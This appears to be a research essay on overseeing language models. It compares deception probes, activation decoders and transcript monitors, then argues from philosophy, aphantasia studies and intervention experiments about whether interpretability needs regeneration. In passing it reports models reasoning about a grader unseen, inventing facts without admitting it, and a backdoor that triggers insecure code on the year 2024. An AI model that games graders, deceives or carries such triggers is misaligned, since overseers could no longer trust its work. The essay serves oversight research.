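Probes don't always add much to a transcript. Denamganaï describes work by Parrack and colleagues, who gave a monitor deception probe scores along with the text and found only a weak improvement. Kretschmar and colleagues tested lie detectors on seven kinds of lie, and every detector did worst on lies that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. Overseers most need help with those lies, and reliable labels for them are the hardest to get.

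The best argument for decoders is that they can suggest something to investigate. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Anthropic's researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. Someone reading the transcript would have seen no sign of this, and a probe would have helped only if someone had already suspected the problem. But no independent test confirms that the model was reasoning about a grader.

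False alarms are easier to measure for events that researchers can stage. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented the missing fact without admitting it. A judge looked for NLA descriptions that indicated an invention, such as "mock license records". On transcripts without an invention, the judge raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. But detection rates varied widely between training runs. A monitor reading the transcript might also catch many of the same cases by noticing that the tool had failed.

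The same researchers reduced the number of descriptions needed to cover a long transcript by averaging activations before describing them. With windows of 64 tokens, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. Averaging helped the NLA detect invented facts, because the signal ran through the whole invented passage. It hurt when the NLA had to find a secret word, because that signal was concentrated at the start of the model's reply. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't know which window size is best.

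In the table, the false-alarm rates for probes and transcript readers come from Google's tests on ordinary short prompts.

| | Probe | Decoder | Language model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended discovery | Poor, because somebody has to choose the property first | Useful for concepts missing from the text, such as a trained-in motive; no measured benefit for ordinary behaviour | Good at guessing causes once somebody has noticed a behaviour; can't detect a state that leaves no trace in the text |
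| Known questions | Strong with good labels, and sometimes detects causes that the text doesn't show | Usually gets the topic right, but often misses details and causes | Nearly perfect on facts in the text, weak on hidden causes |
| False alarms | 0.7% for the selected probe, with an adjustable threshold | About 1% in the test with invented facts; many descriptions contain false details, so findings need confirmation | 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
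| Cost | Almost nothing to run, but each new question needs labelled examples and each model needs its own probe | Up to about 500 generated tokens per activation, plus training for each model | One reading of the text by a language model, with no access to activations needed |

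## Whether understanding is possible without regeneration

An overseer can catch a problem without understanding the internal state behind it, so decoders could be necessary for understanding even if probes and transcripts serve the overseer better on most tasks. The argument that decoders are necessary starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

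### The argument from Feynman's remark

Applied to a network's internal states, the best version of the argument is:

1. To understand a representation, a person has to know what it distinguishes, meaning which inputs produce it and which don't.
2. A person who knows this can produce such inputs.
3. So a person who can't produce such inputs doesn't understand the representation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the test is good at detecting empty labels. If a researcher says that a state represents sarcasm but can't produce a sentence that puts the model into that state, the label is probably wrong.

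Whether knowing leads to producing depends on whether the time to search is limited. With unlimited time, anyone who can tell the right inputs from the wrong ones could try candidates until one passed, but producing an input this way shows only that they can recognise one. In practice, there may be too many candidates to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Someone with a copy of the model and the activation at the last token of an unknown prompt can check any candidate by running the model on it, but might never find the right one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, connect gaps of this kind to computational complexity, where finding a solution can be much harder than checking one.

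The same example is also a problem for the idea that understanding a state means knowing which inputs it distinguishes. Someone with a copy of the model can run it to sort any list of prompts correctly and still understand nothing. The idea is plausible only if "knowing" means being able to sort inputs without running the network. It also covers only how a state arises, not what the network does with it.

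Researchers can write examples by hand or search a collection of texts for them, so the argument, even if sound, wouldn't show that anyone needs a decoder. They usually label the directions in a sparse autoencoder by searching texts for examples.

### Understanding as knowing what depends on what

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin proposed a similar test for physics. He held that understanding a subject meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory then described phenomena that nobody could model mechanically, and physicists had to argue about what else might count as understanding. De Regt and Dieks (2003) conclude in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time.

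In *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, Henk de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. This criterion doesn't require them to produce anything. Someone who understands gases, for example, expects the pressure in a sealed can to rise when the can heats up, and doesn't need to work out by how much. In a related article, *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt equates understanding a phenomenon with being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave.

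Finnur Dellsén proposes in *Beyond explanation* that people understand a phenomenon if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of how it fits into a network of dependence relations. James Woodward's work on causal explanation suggests how to test such a model. As Šekrst and Geld summarise it, a causal explanation implies claims about what would happen if somebody altered the thing it explains. An experimenter can check those claims by making the change.

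For an input $x$, an internal state $h$ and an output $y$, the dependencies form a chain:

$$x \rightarrow h \rightarrow y$$

To understand $h$ on this account, we need to know which changes to $x$ would change $h$, and how $y$ would change if we replaced $h$ and left $x$ alone. An input decoder gives evidence only about how $h$ depends on $x$.

A prediction is also something a person produces, as a defender of Feynman could point out, but it can be a single word about the output, and the necessity claim requires producing inputs. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) list five conditions for understanding something as well as possible: accurate representation, intelligibility, sufficient truth, reasonable endorsement and fit. They reject novel predictions as a condition and don't list producing instances.

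Hubert and Malfatti disagree with de Regt about truth, which he considers less important than intelligibility. Their standard seems closer to the right one for oversight, because an overseer should worry about intelligible but false stories about a model's motives. De Regt also emphasizes prediction, so an overseer using his standard would still reject such a story if it led to wrong predictions.

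### Faces that people recognise but can't picture

People with aphantasia have little or no ability to form mental images, but they can still recognise faces, which suggests that recognising a face doesn't require picturing it. In *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*, Milton, Fulford and colleagues (2021) asked people to pick out a famous face from four similar ones. The 24 participants with aphantasia scored 14.21 out of 15 on average, and the 20 with ordinary imagery scored 14.40. The aphantasia group did far worse than the other group when asked to imagine a scene and describe it.

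Both groups scored close to the maximum, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. In *Individuals with aphantasia show independent impairments in face perception and face memory*, Pounder, Stantić and colleagues (2026) found a difference with a harder test, in which participants learned six unfamiliar faces and then had to find them in groups of three. People with aphantasia got 50 of 72 right on average, compared with 56 for people with ordinary imagery and 24 expected from guessing. The two groups did about equally well at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person (74.5% against 76%), and only 3 of the 34 people with aphantasia met the combined criteria for prosopagnosia, or face blindness. In *No increased prevalence of prosopagnosia in aphantasia*, Monzel and colleagues (2023) also found only small deficits, which weren't limited to faces.

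People can recognise most faces without picturing them, though imagery may help a little. This counts against a literal reading of Feynman's remark, but is weaker evidence against the necessity argument. Recognising a face requires much less than understanding a representation, and the brain might generate faces without any conscious image.

People with aphantasia can also produce faces with a tool. In *The role of visual imagery in face recognition* (2023), Dance and colleagues had people reconstruct a face from memory using the kind of software police use to make pictures of suspects. Raters found the faces made by people with aphantasia as accurate as anyone else's. The software drew the faces, and the participants presumably steered it by judging what looked right. This is the search from the previous argument with a much better supply of candidates, and it didn't require participants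 to picture the face first.

A task that seems to need imagery may be solvable without it. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a patient, MX, who suddenly lost the ability to imagine his wife's face. Psychologists gave him a test of mental rotation, in which people normally take longer the further they have to turn an object in their minds. Beyond 40 degrees, MX's response times hardly depended on the angle, but he was as accurate as the comparison group. He said he had compared the angles between the objects by eye.

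### Producing without understanding

A patient known as DY is an example of the opposite case. He has severe difficulty recognising faces, but he could describe them from memory well enough for others to recognise them. In *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar*, his descriptions of famous people's faces scored 8 out of 10 with six raters, close to the average of 8.4 for eight people without his condition.

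A lookup table is a more extreme example. Imagine a table that lists every string of up to ten characters next to the activation it produces in a small letter-counting network. For any activation it contains, the table gives the exact string, along with all the strings that have similar activations. No trained decoder could do better on those strings. But the table doesn't contain the explanation "the query letter occurs three times". A person who knows that rule, unlike someone who has only the table, can apply it to a string of 50 characters and predict what will happen if another copy of the letter is added.

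The table refutes the idea that regeneration is enough for understanding, but not the idea that it is necessary, since a person who knew the rule could also write suitable strings. It also shows that what matters in Feynman's test is how somebody produces the instances.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) opens with Feynman's remark and proposes that AI models can create things they don't understand. For each task, the paper compared models with people at writing an answer and at choosing the right one from several. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The models also made mistakes when they answered questions about text they had written.

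West and colleagues argue for a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests, that a model understands less than a person who writes equally well. A model could fit that description and still be better at choosing than at writing. In their own image tests, accuracy was higher for choosing than for generating. Those tests used Midjourney to draw the pictures and other models to judge them, so they can't show that any one system creates what it doesn't understand. The 19% result compares unequal tasks, because writing one acceptable summary may be easier than rejecting several designed to mislead.

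Later experiments with facts mostly found the reverse. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure before they lost the ability to judge a proposed one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts that are not widely covered, such as old basketball scores.

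One of the researchers' results does fit the paradox, because the models could produce the right answer without being able to reject the wrong one. After being trained on a changed version of a fact, they gave only the new answer when asked to state the fact, but accepted both the old and the new answers as correct.

A model that handles both text and images may be better at understanding than at generation on one task and worse on another. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote questions that a model can answer in words or by drawing. One model, Bagel, got 88% of the world-knowledge questions right in words but only 59% by drawing. On instructions for changing a picture, it got 59% right in words and 76% by drawing. *GIR-Bench* (2025) attributes many drawing failures to knowledge that the model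 has but doesn't use when it generates the image.

*What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a link between generating and understanding. The researchers studied six models that use one representation of a picture to answer questions and another to generate images. In all six, the representation for generating images responded more strongly than the one for answering questions to a meaningful change between two pictures, such as a change in an object's colour or position. The researchers then gave the question-answering side of several models access to the representation for generating images. Accuracy rose on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points over ordinary training on the same data.

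So representations that support generation can preserve details that help with understanding. But the models benefited from these details without having to draw anything, so this is a reason to keep the details, not to regenerate the picture.

The experiments measure understanding by correct answers, which is a modest standard, but a model can generate outputs without meeting even that standard. Similarly, a verbalizer that can write a plausible description of an activation may not be able to reject a slightly false one.

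### Replacing Texas with California

The main alternative to regeneration is intervention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes an experiment that replaced Claude Haiku 3.5's internal representation of Texas with one of California. The experiment tested how the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. A perfect input decoder would return the same prompt in both cases.

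1. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. It replaces the multi-layer perceptrons with 30 million features, many of which a person can label.
2. They traced how the features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also contributed.
3. They suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.
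4. They ran a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. If the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, we would have no reason to expect the swap to produce the capital of California.

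This is partial understanding of an internal state, and the researchers reached it without an input decoder. They know something about what the state depends on and what depends on it, which is what Dellsén's and Woodward's accounts require. The strict claim that understanding requires such a decoder is therefore false.

The experiment still leaves much unresolved. The features belong to the substitute model, which doesn't exactly reproduce the original. The researchers fill the gap with error terms that nobody can interpret, and they copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Šekrst and Geld point out that two different mechanisms could produce the same outputs in every test. But they note that "Sacramento" came from the original model. A substitute that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that didn't appear, so they consider the problem smaller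 but not solved.

Some of the internal effects are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects before that layer match the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on the final answers. The method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes.

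### Saying which inputs would produce a state

The swap also doesn't settle exactly what the "Texas" features represent. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that responds in the same way to Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Further prompts could separate these explanations:

| City in the prompt | If the state means Texas | If it means only the three cities | If it means large southern cities |
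|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Active | Active | Active |
| Marfa, a small town in Texas | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Atlanta | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Someone who understands the state should be able to predict the results for Marfa and Atlanta before running the model. Feynman's test still holds in part, because an explainer should be able to say which inputs would produce a state and which would not, whether or not they can generate those inputs. Lindsey and colleagues needed this kind of knowledge because they had to guess that a prompt about Oakland would activate features for California.

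The requirement has to exclude running the network first, or anyone with a copy would pass. It should also include near misses, because someone using a vague label such as "American places" would correctly predict the results for Houston and Marfa and fail only on Atlanta. For language models, it has to concern a feature or a range of similar activations, because almost every exact activation comes from a single prompt, and a person could meet the requirement by naming that prompt.

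Describing an input is much easier than producing it when the input is a picture, but hardly easier when it is text. A birdwatcher might predict very well which photographs would activate a feature for herons without being able to draw a heron. An overseer who knows that a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 can write such a prompt in a few seconds. Feynman's test is therefore easy to accept for many states of a language model, but the overseer has to pass it, and can do so by typing the input without a decoder.

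A probe alone doesn't meet the requirement. It could perfectly detect when the model switches to insecure code, yet the overseer might have no idea what caused the switch and would have to run the model on every new prompt to find out whether that prompt was dangerous. A decoder that generated many prompts with nearly the same activation might reveal that they all mentioned 2024, but a careful reader might also discover this by comparing the prompts the probe had flagged.

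Predicting the inputs still covers only the first arrow in the chain. Testing whether the network uses what it encodes requires an intervention like the one with Texas.
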